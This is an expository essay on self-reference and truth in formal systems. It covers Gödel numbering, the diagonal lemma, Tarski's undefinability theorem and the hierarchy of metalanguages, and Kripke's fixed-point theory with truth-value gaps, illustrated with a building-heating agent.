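# Can a formal reasoning system model its own semantics without an external evaluator?

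## What it means for a system to model its own semantics

A reasoning system is anything that stores claims about the world and draws conclusions from them, such as a person, a theorem prover, or a robot with a database. Its semantics consists of what its symbols refer to and the conditions under which its sentences are true. A system can use its symbols well without any account of its semantics, just as people can speak grammatically without having studied grammar. Some systems also represent, at least in part, how their own claims relate to the world. Logicians and philosophers disagree about whether a system can do this completely without relying on something outside it.

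An agent that runs the heating in a small building might store the entry "the room is at 20 degrees" and, next to it, "that entry is correct". The second entry seems redundant, since it tells the agent nothing new about the room. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Useful Idea of Truth* with an imagined AI that is 98% confident that it is a cloudless day and so expects its optical sensors to detect blue. Someone ships the computer to another continent, the sensors detect the purple-black of night, and the AI updates its memory. It can do this without the word "true", as long as it distinguishes what its memory contains from what the sky is like.

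The word "correct" becomes useful in generalisations. Yudkowsky's example is that an accurate map of any city makes you more likely to reach the airport on time. The heating agent might similarly store "entries from the north sensor are usually incorrect in direct sunlight", which lets it discount readings it has not yet received. A list of single entries can't do this, and an agent needs such generalisations to improve how it forms beliefs. So "correct" has to apply to entries in general, which raises three separate problems that people often confuse.

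### Three regresses

One problem is how to define truth. The agent can start with a condition for each entry about rooms and radiators: "the room is at 20 degrees" is correct if and only if the room is at 20 degrees. Logicians call this kind of equivalence a T-sentence. But "that entry is correct" is also an entry, so it needs its own condition, as does any entry about its correctness. The agent could use a separate word for each level, with "correct₁" for entries about the building, "correct₂" for entries about correctness₁, and so on. Each level then has an object language, whose sentences are evaluated, and a richer metalanguage, in which the evaluation is stated. No language in the series can define correctness for all its own sentences. A single word "correct" for every level would be simpler, but it would let the agent write "this entry is not correct", which leads to a contradiction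 because the entry is correct if and only if it is not correct.

Interpretation raises a different problem, which is what a symbol such as "room" refers to. The agent might store "'room' refers to the space inside these four walls", but then "space" and "walls" need interpreting. A table that pairs "room" with sensor channel 7 doesn't solve this on its own, because "channel 7" is another symbol in the table. Any definition the agent adds will also need interpreting. An agent that had no concept of truth and stored no entries about correctness would face the same problem.

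Suppose the agent infers "switch the boiler off" from its stored entries and wants to certify that its rules of inference never lead from correct entries to incorrect ones. Any argument for this must itself follow rules. If they are the same rules, the argument assumes what it should establish, and if they are new ones, something has to certify those. Logic has a precise version of this problem, which concerns consistency. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, no consistent formal system with a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. By a later theorem of Martin Löb, such a system also cannot prove every instance of "if this system proves φ, then φ". A system's proof of its own consistency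 would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem only concerns proof within the system itself, and for many systems mathematicians have good consistency arguments from elsewhere.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. If the heating agent had a metalanguage that flawlessly defined "correct" for all its entries about the building, the definition would include the clause that "room" refers to the room, and the last word of that clause would still need interpreting. If the symbol were wired to one thermometer so that nobody could dispute what it stands for, the agent might still reason badly from the reading. A proof checker can verify every line of a derivation even when nothing has fixed what the derivation is about.

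### Syntax, proof and truth

Syntax is the part of a language that depends only on the shapes and order of its symbols. A formal system adds axioms and rules of inference, and a machine must always be able to tell whether a given string is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas that passes these checks, which can be done without knowing what the formulas mean.

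Symbols get their meaning from an interpretation, which assigns objects and relations to them and so makes each sentence true or false. The string 0′ = 0 is false if 0 stands for zero and the stroke for "the next number", but true in a world with a single object that is its own successor.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that truth and provability within a formal system are different. Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable, although either that statement or its negation is true under the intended interpretation. Another system can always prove the statement, trivially by adopting it as an axiom, so the theorem does not show that some truths are beyond all proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a system leaves a statement open, some interpretations of its axioms make the statement true and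 others make it false, and that these include interpretations with extra "infinite" objects that come after all the ordinary numbers. So even in arithmetic, where everything is exact, adding more axioms of the same sort will not determine which of these structures the system is about.

### How a sentence comes to refer to itself

A system that deals only in numbers can represent its own sentences if they are coded as numbers, as Gödel showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes one scheme, in which 0 has the symbol number 1, the stroke has 2 and the equals sign has 5. The expression 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Decoding is just as mechanical. Factoring 18 into 2¹ × 3² gives the sequence 1, 2, which stands for the expression 0′.

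Proofs get numbers in the same way, so facts about syntax become facts about arithmetic. One arithmetical function takes the code of a formula to the code of its negation. Another takes the codes of a formula and a numeral to the code of the formula with that numeral filled in. An arithmetical relation holds between the code of a proof and the code of what it proves.

What remains is to get one particular sentence to refer to itself. Quotation alone will not do it. As the logician Richard Zach points out, a sentence cannot contain itself in quotation marks, and for much the same reason it cannot contain the numeral for its own code. The way round is to have the sentence *describe* how to build a certain sentence, and to arrange that the recipe yields the sentence you started with. The philosopher W. V. Quine found a way to do this in English, and a harmless variant of his sentence goes:

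"Makes an English sentence when written after its own quotation" makes an English sentence when written after its own quotation.

Writing the words in quotation marks after their own quotation produces the whole displayed sentence. The sentence therefore describes itself as an English sentence without using the word "this". The same construction works for any other property.

Formal languages usually achieve self-reference through substitution. *Languages in which self reference is possible* (Smullyan, 1957) illustrates this with a tiny language. Enclosing an expression in asterisks forms its quotation, which names the expression. Putting `D` before a name forms a name for the *diagonalization* of the named expression, which is the result of replacing each `x` in the expression with the expression's quotation. In `D*Dx*`, the part `*Dx*` names `Dx`, so the whole expression names the diagonalization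 of `Dx`. Replacing the `x` in `Dx` with `*Dx*` gives `D*Dx*`, so `D*Dx*` names itself.

The general result, called the diagonal lemma, is that for any predicate of codes there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that its own code satisfies that predicate. The lemma requires very little arithmetic. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference* derives it in Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no principle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the following short proof.

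1. Let A(x) be any formula with one blank, x. Let S(x, n, y) be the arithmetical formula that holds when y is the code of what you get by putting the numeral for n into the blank of the formula with code x.
2. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y [A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)]. In words: if you put the code x into the blank of the formula that x codes, the code of the result has property A.
3. B(x) is itself a formula, so it has a code. Call it k.
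4. Put k into the blank of B(x), and call the resulting sentence C. So C is ∃y [A(y) ∧ S(k, k, y)].
5. Exactly one y satisfies S(k, k, y), namely the code of B(k), and B(k) is C. The system can prove this. Writing ⌜C⌝ for the code of C, it therefore proves C ↔ A(⌜C⌝).

The diagonal lemma proves only that a sentence is equivalent to the statement that its own code has property A. This does not mean that the sentence "says of itself" that it has A, as people often put it, because an equivalence can hold for unrelated reasons. For example, let A(x) be "x is even". The sentence 0 = 0 is true, and its code, 2430, is even, so the system can prove that 0 = 0 if and only if the code of "0 = 0" is even, even though 0 = 0 is not about its own code. Smullyan notes the same weakness and adds that the equivalence is enough for his purpose, proving the limitative theorems. It is not enough to show that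 a system can represent its own *meaning*, because two sentences can have the same truth value but different meanings.

Still, a system can describe its own text without paradox, and the difficulty begins only with truth and reference. The heating agent can store "this entry is longer than the previous one", or a count of its own entries. It can even describe what it can prove. Applying the lemma to "is not provable in this system" produces a sentence that the system cannot prove if it is consistent, which is a limitation but not a contradiction. But if the system also contains every T-sentence, applying the lemma to "is not true" produces a contradiction. Reference causes similar trouble. The description "the least number that no description of fewer than 100 symbols refers to" itself has fewer than 100 symbols, so if it refers to a number, it refers to one that it cannot refer to.

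### Circles, endless chains and contradictions

Objections to self-modelling often move from "this account is circular" or "this never ends" straight to "this is impossible". That is too quick.

A definition can be circular and still work. "The tallest person in the room" picks someone out by referring to a group that includes that person. Other circular references leave a question unsettled. If the agent stores "this entry is correct", you can suppose the entry correct or incorrect without conflict, and nothing decides between the two. A contradiction is much worse because each possible answer refutes itself.

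An endless chain need not be contradictory either. If infinitely many sentences each state that the next one is true, they can consistently be all true or all false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) notes that chains are always consistent when each sentence refers to only finitely many later ones, and contrasts them with a chain devised by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which every sentence states that *all* the later ones are untrue. Suppose some sentence in Yablo's chain is true. Then all the later ones are untrue, including the next. But since everything after that next sentence is untrue, as it states, it is also true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence in the chain is true. But then all the sentences after the first are untrue, which makes the first one true. A contradiction can therefore arise without a loop of reference, and neither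 a loop nor an endless chain always produces one.

The three regresses differ in this respect. The regress of truth definitions arises from a proved contradiction, at least for a language with classical logic, enough arithmetic and all its own T-sentences. Stopping that regress requires giving up one of these. The regress of interpretation has no such theorem behind it. It is a chain of explanations, and whether it is harmful depends on whether the earlier symbols can have meaning only once the later ones do. Certification looks more like a circle that establishes too little, since a bad set of rules might pass its own test as easily as a good one.

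### What an external evaluator would be

In the claim that a system needs an external evaluator, "evaluator" can therefore mean three things. First, it can mean a richer language used to define truth for the system's own language. A single machine could hold both languages in memory, so this evaluator need not be a person or a separate device. Second, it can mean an interpreter, a person or thing that gives the system's symbols their reference. Third, it can mean a checker of the system's reasoning, which might be a person, another program, or a stronger set of axioms.

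Six views give different answers, and three of them concern truth. The first is that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, so defining it always requires a richer metalanguage. The second is that a language can contain its own truth predicate if it has truth-value gaps, meaning that some of its sentences are neither true nor false. The third is that approximate self-knowledge is enough, because a system can assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin, though never exactly.

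The other three views are mainly about what symbols mean. The first holds that symbols need an interpreter outside the system, because shapes and rules never amount to meaning, which has to come from whoever reads or uses the symbols. The second holds that selection gives symbols their meaning, so no reader is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a representation represents depends on "the functions of the systems that produce or ...". A function here is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected something for. The third holds that no account of meaning from outside is needed, because a system already competent in its language can use that language to state what its words mean.

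## The view that truth needs a richer language

The view that truth needs a richer metalanguage comes from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. In a 1933 monograph, he showed how to define truth for many formal languages. He also proved that a consistent language with enough arithmetic and ordinary logic can't define truth for all of its own sentences.

### What a definition of truth has to achieve

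Philosophers had long explained truth as agreement with reality. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, found such phrases too unclear to serve as definitions and proposed a test instead. A definition of truth for a language is adequate if it implies every T-sentence for that language. An example of a T-sentence is "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006), the monograph's version of the test also requires the definition to imply that only sentences are true.

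Any two definitions of truth that pass the test apply "true" to the same sentences. Under each of them, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and the same goes for every other sentence in the language. People who disagree about the nature of truth can therefore still agree on which sentences the word applies to. Tarski also required the definition to explain "true" without using "true" or any other unexplained semantic word, such as "refers".

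Defining truth is easy for a language with finitely many sentences. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski takes a language with 1,000 sentences and lists them. A sentence is true if and only if it is "snow is white" and snow is white, or it is "grass is red" and grass is red, and so on to the thousandth. This definition contains all 1,000 sentences as parts, so it can't be one of them, and even in this simple case it lies outside the language.

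### A truth definition for a toy language

Most languages have infinitely many sentences, since you can always put another "not" in front. A definition of truth can't list them all, so it has to work from the way sentences are built.

Suppose the heating agent's building has a hall, a kitchen and a cellar. The object language has two names, h for the hall and k for the kitchen, but no name for the cellar. It has one predicate, W, for "is warm". It also has ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∀ for "every", and variables x, y, z and so on, which range over the rooms. The metalanguage is English with a few technical words.

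The truth of a sentence built with ¬ or ∧ can be worked out from the truth of its parts, but this fails for ∀x W(x), "every room is warm". The part W(x) is neither true nor false, like "it is warm" when nothing has settled what "it" is. Trying each name in place of x doesn't help either, because some rooms may have no name. Suppose the hall and kitchen are warm and the cellar is cold, but only the hall and kitchen have names, h and k. Then W(h) and W(k) are both true but ∀x W(x) is false.

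Tarski therefore began with a relation called satisfaction. An assignment s maps each variable to a room, and the following clauses determine which formulas s satisfies.

1. s satisfies W(h) if and only if the hall is warm, and W(k) if and only if the kitchen is warm. It satisfies W(x) if and only if the room that s gives to x is warm, and likewise for the other variables.
2. s satisfies ¬F if and only if s does not satisfy F.
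3. s satisfies F ∧ G if and only if s satisfies F and s satisfies G.
4. s satisfies ∀x F if and only if F is satisfied by s and by every assignment that differs from s only in the room it gives to x. The same clause holds for the other variables.

A sentence is a formula in which ∀ governs every variable. A sentence is true if and only if every assignment satisfies it.

By clause 3, an assignment s satisfies the sentence W(h) ∧ ¬∀x W(x) if and only if it satisfies both W(h) and ¬∀x W(x). By clause 1, s satisfies W(h) if and only if the hall is warm. By clause 2, s satisfies ¬∀x W(x) if and only if it does not satisfy ∀x W(x). By clause 4, s satisfies ∀x W(x) if and only if W(x) is satisfied when x is assigned the hall, the kitchen and the cellar in turn, which means that all three rooms are warm. These conditions are the same for every assignment, so "W(h) ∧ ¬∀x W(x)" is true if and only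 if the hall is warm and not every room is warm, which is the T-sentence for that sentence. The same procedure yields a T-sentence for every other sentence of the language.

Somebody still has to check the temperature of the rooms to find out whether the sentence is true. Tarski makes this point with a theorem of school geometry, that the three bisectors of a triangle meet at one point. Under the truth definition, the theorem is true if the bisectors do meet, but you need geometry to find out whether they do.

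The clauses define satisfaction for long formulas in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones, so "satisfies" still appears on both sides of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* describes how to remove it from the defining side. A relation between assignments and formulas is called a satisfaction relation if it obeys all the clauses, and one can prove that there is exactly one. Then s satisfies F if and only if there is a satisfaction relation that holds between s and F. This definition is explicit, but it refers to relations that cover infinitely many formulas at once, while the toy language can refer only to rooms.

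Clause 3 uses the word "and" to deal with ∧, which might look circular. Tarski answered a similar charge from a critic, who said that logic books explain "and" and "if" with tables of true and false, so a definition of truth that uses those words is circular. Tarski replied that a system of logic does not define its connectives that way. It leaves some undefined and uses them to define others, as when "p or q" abbreviates "if not p, then q". The tables follow from the truth definition, which does not depend on them. The reply is sound, but it also means that the definition is no help to someone who doesn't already understand "and", "hall" and "warm".

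### The liar sentence

Could a language contain such a definition for itself? Tarski had only one sentence printed in red on a page of the June 1969 *Scientific American*. It stated that the sentence in red on that page was false. If it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true.

This version depends on a fact about a magazine, but the arithmetical version needs no such fact, so banning sentences that refer to pages wouldn't avoid the problem. Let S be a formal system with classical logic and enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma.

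1. Suppose S has a formula T(x) such that, for every sentence φ of S, it proves the T-sentence T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.
2. If T(x) is a formula of S, so is its negation, ¬T(x). Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬T(x) gives a sentence L that S proves equivalent to the claim that T does not hold of L's code: L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝). This L is the liar sentence.
3. L is a sentence of S, so by step 1 S also proves T(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, S proves T(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝), which is a contradiction.

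So if S is consistent, it has no such formula. Step 2 alone shows where any proposed truth predicate T fails, because L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝) contradicts the T-sentence for L. S therefore refutes at least one T-sentence for every candidate, and the diagonal lemma shows how to construct L.

A second version of the theorem concerns truth rather than provability. Suppose some formula T(x) in the language of arithmetic held of exactly the codes of the sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers. The sentence L, formed as before, is equivalent to ¬T(⌜L⌝). If L is true, T holds of its code, so ¬T(⌜L⌝) is false and so is L. If L is false, T does not hold of its code, so ¬T(⌜L⌝) is true and so is L. Both cases are contradictory, so no such formula exists, and truth in arithmetic is not definable in arithmetic.

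The two versions rest on different assumptions.

| | Truth in arithmetic | Consistent theories |
|---|---|---|
| What T(x) is supposed to do | Hold of exactly the codes of true sentences | Have all its T-sentences as theorems |
| Logic | The language has negation, and every sentence is true or false but not both | The theory has negation and the classical rules of proof |
| Self-reference | L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝) is true of the ordinary numbers | The theory proves L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝) |
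| Axioms | None, since the result is about the numbers and the vocabulary | The theory is consistent, but its axioms may be false |

Adding axioms doesn't affect the version about arithmetic, as long as the vocabulary stays the same. The version about theories applies even to a system that proves many false statements about numbers, provided the system is consistent.

### What the theorem rules out

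In classical logic, a self-applied truth predicate that meets Tarski's test leads to a contradiction, which is a worse problem than circularity. Tarski's example of circularity is a book review that contains the sentence "Not every sentence in this book is true". The T-sentence for that sentence has "true" on both sides, so it is useless in a definition of truth. It is still a good statement, though, and you can check the reviewer's claim by reading the book. The liar sentence leaves nothing to check, because its T-sentence contradicts something the system already proves. Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a heating agent that accepted all of its own T-sentences could derive both that it should switch the boiler off and that it should not.

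One response is to drop the word "true". Tarski discusses a proposal to allow it only in phrases such as "it is true that all cats are black", which can be shortened to "all cats are black". This leaves the liar sentence without meaning, but it does the same to a historian's conjecture that all the theorems in an ancient mathematician's lost works are true. The historian can't avoid the word by writing out the theorems, because nobody alive has read them.

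Another response is to leave "true" undefined and add T-sentences as axioms. This is safe if the axioms cover only sentences that don't contain "true". Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and the original system could prove those by defining "true" with a list, as for the 1,000-sentence language. So if the original system was consistent, the enlarged one is too. *Varieties of truth definitions* (Gruza and Łełyk, 2023) similarly treats a truth definition for arithmetic as a sentence that includes a weak theory of arithmetic and proves, for some formula, the T-sentence of every arithmetical sentence. The contradiction returns once the axioms include T-sentences for sentences that contain "true", because the earlier proof of the contradiction works whether T is defined or added.

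A system can still describe what it can prove under the theorem, and Tarski uses this difference between proof and truth in a short argument for incompleteness. Arithmetic can define the set of provable sentences but not the set of true ones, so the two sets differ. If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, every provable sentence is true, so some true sentences must be unprovable.

This view also doesn't apply to every language. In elementary geometry and the elementary algebra of the real numbers, a sentence is provable exactly when it is true, and Tarski found a mechanical procedure for deciding which sentences about the real numbers are true. These theories do not include the arithmetic of the whole numbers, and their languages may be too weak to define provability. They avoid the liar sentence because they can't describe their own sentences.

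The result extends from truth to the rest of semantics. Tarski reports that reference, satisfaction and definability each lead to a contradiction if a language with ordinary logic applies them to all of its own expressions and they satisfy the corresponding adequacy conditions.

### Truth up to a fixed complexity

Arithmetic can define truth for many of its own sentences. Logicians measure the complexity of an arithmetical sentence by how often the quantifiers "some number" and "every number" alternate at its start. "Every number has a larger prime" has one alternation, because it means "for every number there is some larger number that is prime". Quantifiers with a limit, such as "some number below 100", don't count, because checking them takes only a finite search.

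The lowest level contains the sentences in which every quantifier is bounded. A mechanical calculation decides whether such a sentence is true. Arithmetic can code a finite calculation as a number, so it has a formula, True₀, that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences of this kind. The next level contains sentences of the form "for some x, F(x)", where F has only bounded quantifiers. Such a sentence is true if and only if there is a number m for which True₀ holds of the code of F(m), and this condition can be written as a formula of arithmetic, True₁. Each further alternation between "for some" and "for all" adds one more quantifier to the definition of truth.

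Let Trueₙ be a truth predicate for sentences that begin with "some" and have at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers. *Topics in Nonstandard Arithmetic 7* (2020), a blog post that follows the logician Richard Kaye's textbook treatment, states that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, proves a T-sentence for each such sentence φ: φ holds if and only if Trueₙ holds of φ's code. Peano arithmetic therefore proves T-sentences about sentences of its own language.

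Applying the diagonal lemma to "not Trueₙ" gives a sentence Lₙ that is equivalent to the claim that Trueₙ does not hold of the code of Lₙ. This time there is no contradiction, because Lₙ lies outside the range of Trueₙ. For n of at least 1, Trueₙ is about as complex as the sentences it covers, but its negation is not, because negation turns every "some" into "every". Trueₙ holds only of sentences in its range, so it does not hold of Lₙ, which makes Lₙ true. Trueₙ₊₁ covers Lₙ and classifies it correctly, but has a liar sentence of its own.

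Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one that falls within the range of some predicate in this series. However, arithmetic cannot define truth as "Trueₙ holds of the sentence for some n", because n is a label we attach from outside to an endless series of different formulas, each with more quantifiers than the last, and not a variable that a formula can contain. Joining all these formulas with "or" would produce an infinitely long formula, and formulas must be finite.

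A more complex formula of arithmetic could not define arithmetical truth either. Any formula T(x) has some fixed complexity. If T defined truth, then for any property F of numbers that arithmetic can express, you could replace "m has F" with "T holds of the code of the sentence F(m)", and every such property would be expressible at roughly the complexity of T. But diagonal arguments show that each level of complexity includes properties that no formula from a lower level expresses.

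The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same situation in set theory, in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all their proofs. The logician Azriel Levy found a truth definition for each level of complexity in set theory, but no single definition covers all levels. The partial definitions might be enough for a practical agent. If every entry it needed to evaluate had at most five alternations, it could define truth for all of them in its own language. It still could not state a single rule about all the sentences it can form.

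### The hierarchy of languages

Tarski defines truth for a whole language, the object language, in a second language, the metalanguage. The metalanguage must contain the object language or a translation of it, because the right-hand side of each T-sentence repeats or translates the sentence named on the left. It also needs a name for every sentence of the object language, and logical words such as "if and only if". Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a further metalanguage, and so on without end.

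The liar paradox does not reappear at the higher level. The metalanguage defines a truth predicate, Tr, for the object language, and it may well contain a sentence equivalent to the claim that Tr does not hold of that same sentence. But Tr applies only to sentences of the object language, so the claim is correct and the sentence is true, just as Lₙ was.

Tarski required the metalanguage to be "essentially richer" than the object language in its logical part, so not every addition is enough to define truth. If the heating agent adds the names of a hundred more buildings, it gains vocabulary but no new power to define truth. Adding names for sentences is not enough either, since arithmetic can already name sentences by coding them as numbers. If you can translate the whole metalanguage back into the object language so that theorems remain theorems, you can rebuild the liar sentence there, and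 the supposed truth definition fails.

In the logical systems that Tarski used, how rich a language is depends on the kind of object its variables range over. First-order variables range over individuals, second-order variables over classes of individuals, third-order variables over classes of such classes, and so on. The variables of ordinary arithmetic range over numbers. The satisfaction relation for the whole of arithmetic corresponds to an infinite set of numbers, so in a language that also has variables for *sets* of numbers, one can state that such a relation exists and use it to define arithmetical truth. Defining truth for that second language requires a still stronger language.

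Tarski changed his mind about which languages could have a definition of truth. In 1933, according to Gruber's *Carnap's Contribution to Tarski's Truth* (2015), he concluded that truth could not be defined for a language that already has variables of every finite order. The metalanguages he allowed also had only finite orders, so none was of higher order than such a language. In a postscript two years later, he accepted metalanguages with orders beyond all the finite ones, which let him define truth for these languages. He still required the metalanguage to be of higher order than the object language. Scholars continue to disagree about how to read the postscript.

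He admitted that he had no easy general definition of "essentially richer". The phrase might mean only "rich enough to define truth for the object language", which would make it trivial that truth needs an essentially richer language. But for languages with a clear order, the condition has independent content, since you can tell which orders a language has before asking anything about truth.

Defining truth in a richer language doesn't require a second mind. A mathematician who learns set theory after arithmetic can define truth for arithmetic without consulting anyone. A single theorem prover that works in set theory can do the same, because it can state and prove everything that arithmetic can and also has the sets needed to define arithmetical truth. The theorem doesn't favor humans over machines either, since having a human speaker doesn't make an exactly specified language able to define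 its own truth. Whether a system has good reason to trust the stronger theory it moves to is a question about certification.

### No language at the top

A well-known objection to the hierarchy concerns claims about all its levels at once, such as "Every language in the hierarchy has a metalanguage that defines truth for it". If this claim belongs to a language at some level, it is partly about truth in higher-level languages, and its own language can't define that. If it belongs to no level, then at least one meaningful language lies outside the hierarchy, and Tarski has not explained truth for it. Tarski himself seems to describe the entire hierarchy in ordinary English, as though from outside it. Simple generalisations run into the same problem. With a separate word for truth at each level, you can state that no sentence is both true₁ and not true₁, and repeat this for true₂ and true₃,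 but you can't state it for all levels together.

Part of Tarski's answer is that nobody needs a language for everything. Chemists need names for elements and molecules but not for sentences. Linguists need names for the expressions of the languages they study, but the language they write in need not contain names for its own expressions. He claimed not to understand why some people believed there is only one genuine language.

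A Tarskian can add that any *definite* collection of levels can be described from a further level, as Tarski's 1935 postscript did for all the finite orders together. On this reading, the general theory is a method for taking any exactly specified language and constructing a richer one that defines truth for it. A Tarskian can apply this method to each language in turn without having one true statement that covers every possible language.

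Tarski agreed that English is universal, in the sense that speakers expect to be able to express anything in it, including claims about the truth of English sentences. But English has no exact rules about which strings are sentences or which sentences one may assert, so he didn't conclude that it is inconsistent. He guessed that an exact language as close as possible to English would be inconsistent.

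Moving to a richer language is a complete answer for a mathematician who wants to define truth for a given theory, but it is less satisfying for an agent that wants to describe its own semantics. The agent can enrich its language and then define truth for the old one, but it never has a definition that covers everything it can currently express. A Tarskian would say that we should expect this from Tarski's theorem, and that the agent loses nothing it needs for any particular inquiry.

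The separate truth predicates are harder to defend as a description of how people speak. English has one word "true", and speakers use it without choosing a level. Sometimes they could not choose one. In Saul Kripke's example, Nixon and Dean each make a claim about the truth of everything the other has said about Watergate.

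## The view that truth-value gaps let a language describe itself

In an example from Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), President Nixon and the White House lawyer John Dean each claim that everything the other says about Watergate is false, and each means to include the other's claim. If "false" has a fixed level and applies only to sentences of lower levels, they can't both succeed, because each claim would have to be on a higher level than the other.

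Yet the facts can settle both claims. Suppose Dean's only other remark was that the Watergate building is in Washington. That is true, so Nixon's claim is false, regardless of whether Dean's is true. Suppose also that Nixon's only other remark was that the building is in Chicago. Then everything Nixon has said is false, so Dean's claim is true.

Kripke also describes a case in which the facts turn an ordinary remark into a paradox. Jones says that most of Nixon's claims about Watergate are false. Apart from one claim, half of what Nixon has said about Watergate is true and half is false. The remaining claim is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Jones has said nothing else on the subject, his remark is true if and only if it is false. The same words would be harmless if the facts were different, so you can't avoid paradox by banning sentences of a certain form without also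 banning many ordinary ones.

### Rules for sentences with undefined parts

Kripke instead uses a single word "true" that applies to sentences of its own language, some of which are neither true nor false. He treats a sentence as an attempt to make a statement. A meaningful sentence can fail to make one if the circumstances are bad enough, as Jones's does. "Undefined" therefore means that a sentence has no truth value, not that it has a third one.

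The construction needs rules for sentences with undefined parts. Kripke mainly uses the "strong" three-valued rules of the logician Stephen Kleene.

- "Not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and undefined if A is undefined.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and undefined otherwise.
- "A and B" is false if at least one part is false, true if both are true, and undefined otherwise.
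- "Some" works like a long "or", and "every" like a long "and".

A sentence can have a truth value under these rules even if some of its parts don't. "Snow is white or the liar is true" is true because snow is white. If Dean says one true thing, "everything Dean says is false" is false, even if other things he says have no truth value.

### Building the truth predicate in stages

Kripke imagines explaining "true" to someone who doesn't know the word. The learner may assert that a sentence is true exactly when they may assert the sentence itself, and may deny that it is true exactly when they may deny the sentence. At first this rule helps only with sentences that don't contain "true". A learner who can assert "snow is white" can also assert that "snow is white" is true. If a newspaper printed "snow is white", the learner can then infer that some sentence in that newspaper is true, and can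 go on to call that conclusion true as well.

The formal version starts with a language that can describe its own syntax and in which every sentence is either true or false. It then adds a truth predicate, T.

1. At stage 0, T is undefined for everything. The Kleene rules still give a value to every sentence that doesn't contain T, and to some that do.
2. At stage 1, T is true of the sentences that were true at stage 0, false of those that were false, and undefined for the rest. Evaluating all the sentences again gives values to some new ones.
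3. Each further stage updates T in the same way from the stage before.
4. After all the finite stages comes a stage that pools their results. T is now true of every sentence that was true at some finite stage, and false of every sentence that was false at one. The process then continues from there.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | End of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | true | true | true | true |
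| "Snow is white" is true | undefined | true | true | true |
| "'Snow is white' is true" is true | undefined | undefined | true | true |
| The liar: this sentence is not true | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| The truth-teller: this sentence is true | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The liar can have a value at a stage only if T already has a value for it, which requires the liar to have had a value at an earlier stage. So there can be no first stage at which the liar has a value. The same is true of the truth-teller.

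Step 4 matters for generalisations about the whole series that begins in the first three rows of the table. Each sentence in that series becomes true at some finite stage, but "every sentence in the series is true" becomes true only after the results are pooled.

### Why the process must end

The Kleene rules give a sentence a truth value only when the parts that already have values are enough to determine it, so later assigning values to the other parts can't change it. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

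Each stage therefore either gives a value to at least one new sentence or changes nothing. The stages can outnumber any given infinite collection, but the language has a fixed collection of sentences, so some stage must add nothing new. At that stage, T is true of exactly the sentences that are true and false of exactly those that are false. This is called a fixed point because repeating the process leaves it unchanged.

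If the heating agent had 100 entries and used "correct" only of those entries, it would reach a fixed point after at most 100 rounds. For the language of arithmetic, Kripke reports that the process ends at the first "nonrecursive" ordinal, which means the stages go on for longer than any ordering a computer program could set out. The fixed point exists as a mathematical object, but no program can list all the sentences that are true in it.

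Tarski's theorem doesn't rule this language out, because his proof assumes that every sentence is true or false, and in this language the liar sentence and its T-sentence are both undefined.

The gaps do make the language awkward to reason in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains that even "if A, then A" isn't true for every sentence A, because under these rules it means "not A, or A", which is undefined when A is undefined. For the same reason, some of the language's T-sentences aren't true, even though a sentence and the claim that it is true are always both true, both false or both undefined.

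### Grounded sentences

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value at the smallest fixed point, which you reach by starting with T undefined everywhere. A grounded sentence's level is the first stage at which it has a value. These definitions make precise the idea that a grounded sentence's truth value is ultimately settled by sentences that don't mention truth.

In the Watergate example, the two remarks about the building get their values at stage 0. At stage 1, T is true of Dean's remark about Washington, so Nixon's claim about Dean is false. At stage 2, T is false of both of Nixon's sentences, so Dean's claim about Nixon is true. Nixon's claim therefore has level 1 and Dean's has level 2, but neither man had to choose a level, and with different facts the order could have been reversed. If everything else the two men had said were false, both claims would be ungrounded. Either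 could then be true with the other false, and nothing would determine which.

The truth-teller is also ungrounded. If you start the process with T true of the truth-teller, you reach a larger fixed point in which it is true, and if you start with T false of it, you reach one in which it is false. The liar has no truth value at any fixed point, and Kripke defines paradoxical sentences as those with this property. Grounded sentences have the same truth value at every fixed point.

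He regards the smallest fixed point as probably the most natural model of the ordinary idea of truth, but he doesn't insist on it, and any monotone rules can replace Kleene's. One alternative, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, counts a sentence as true if it comes out true however you fill in the gaps. Under this rule, "The liar is true or it is not true" is true even though neither half is true.

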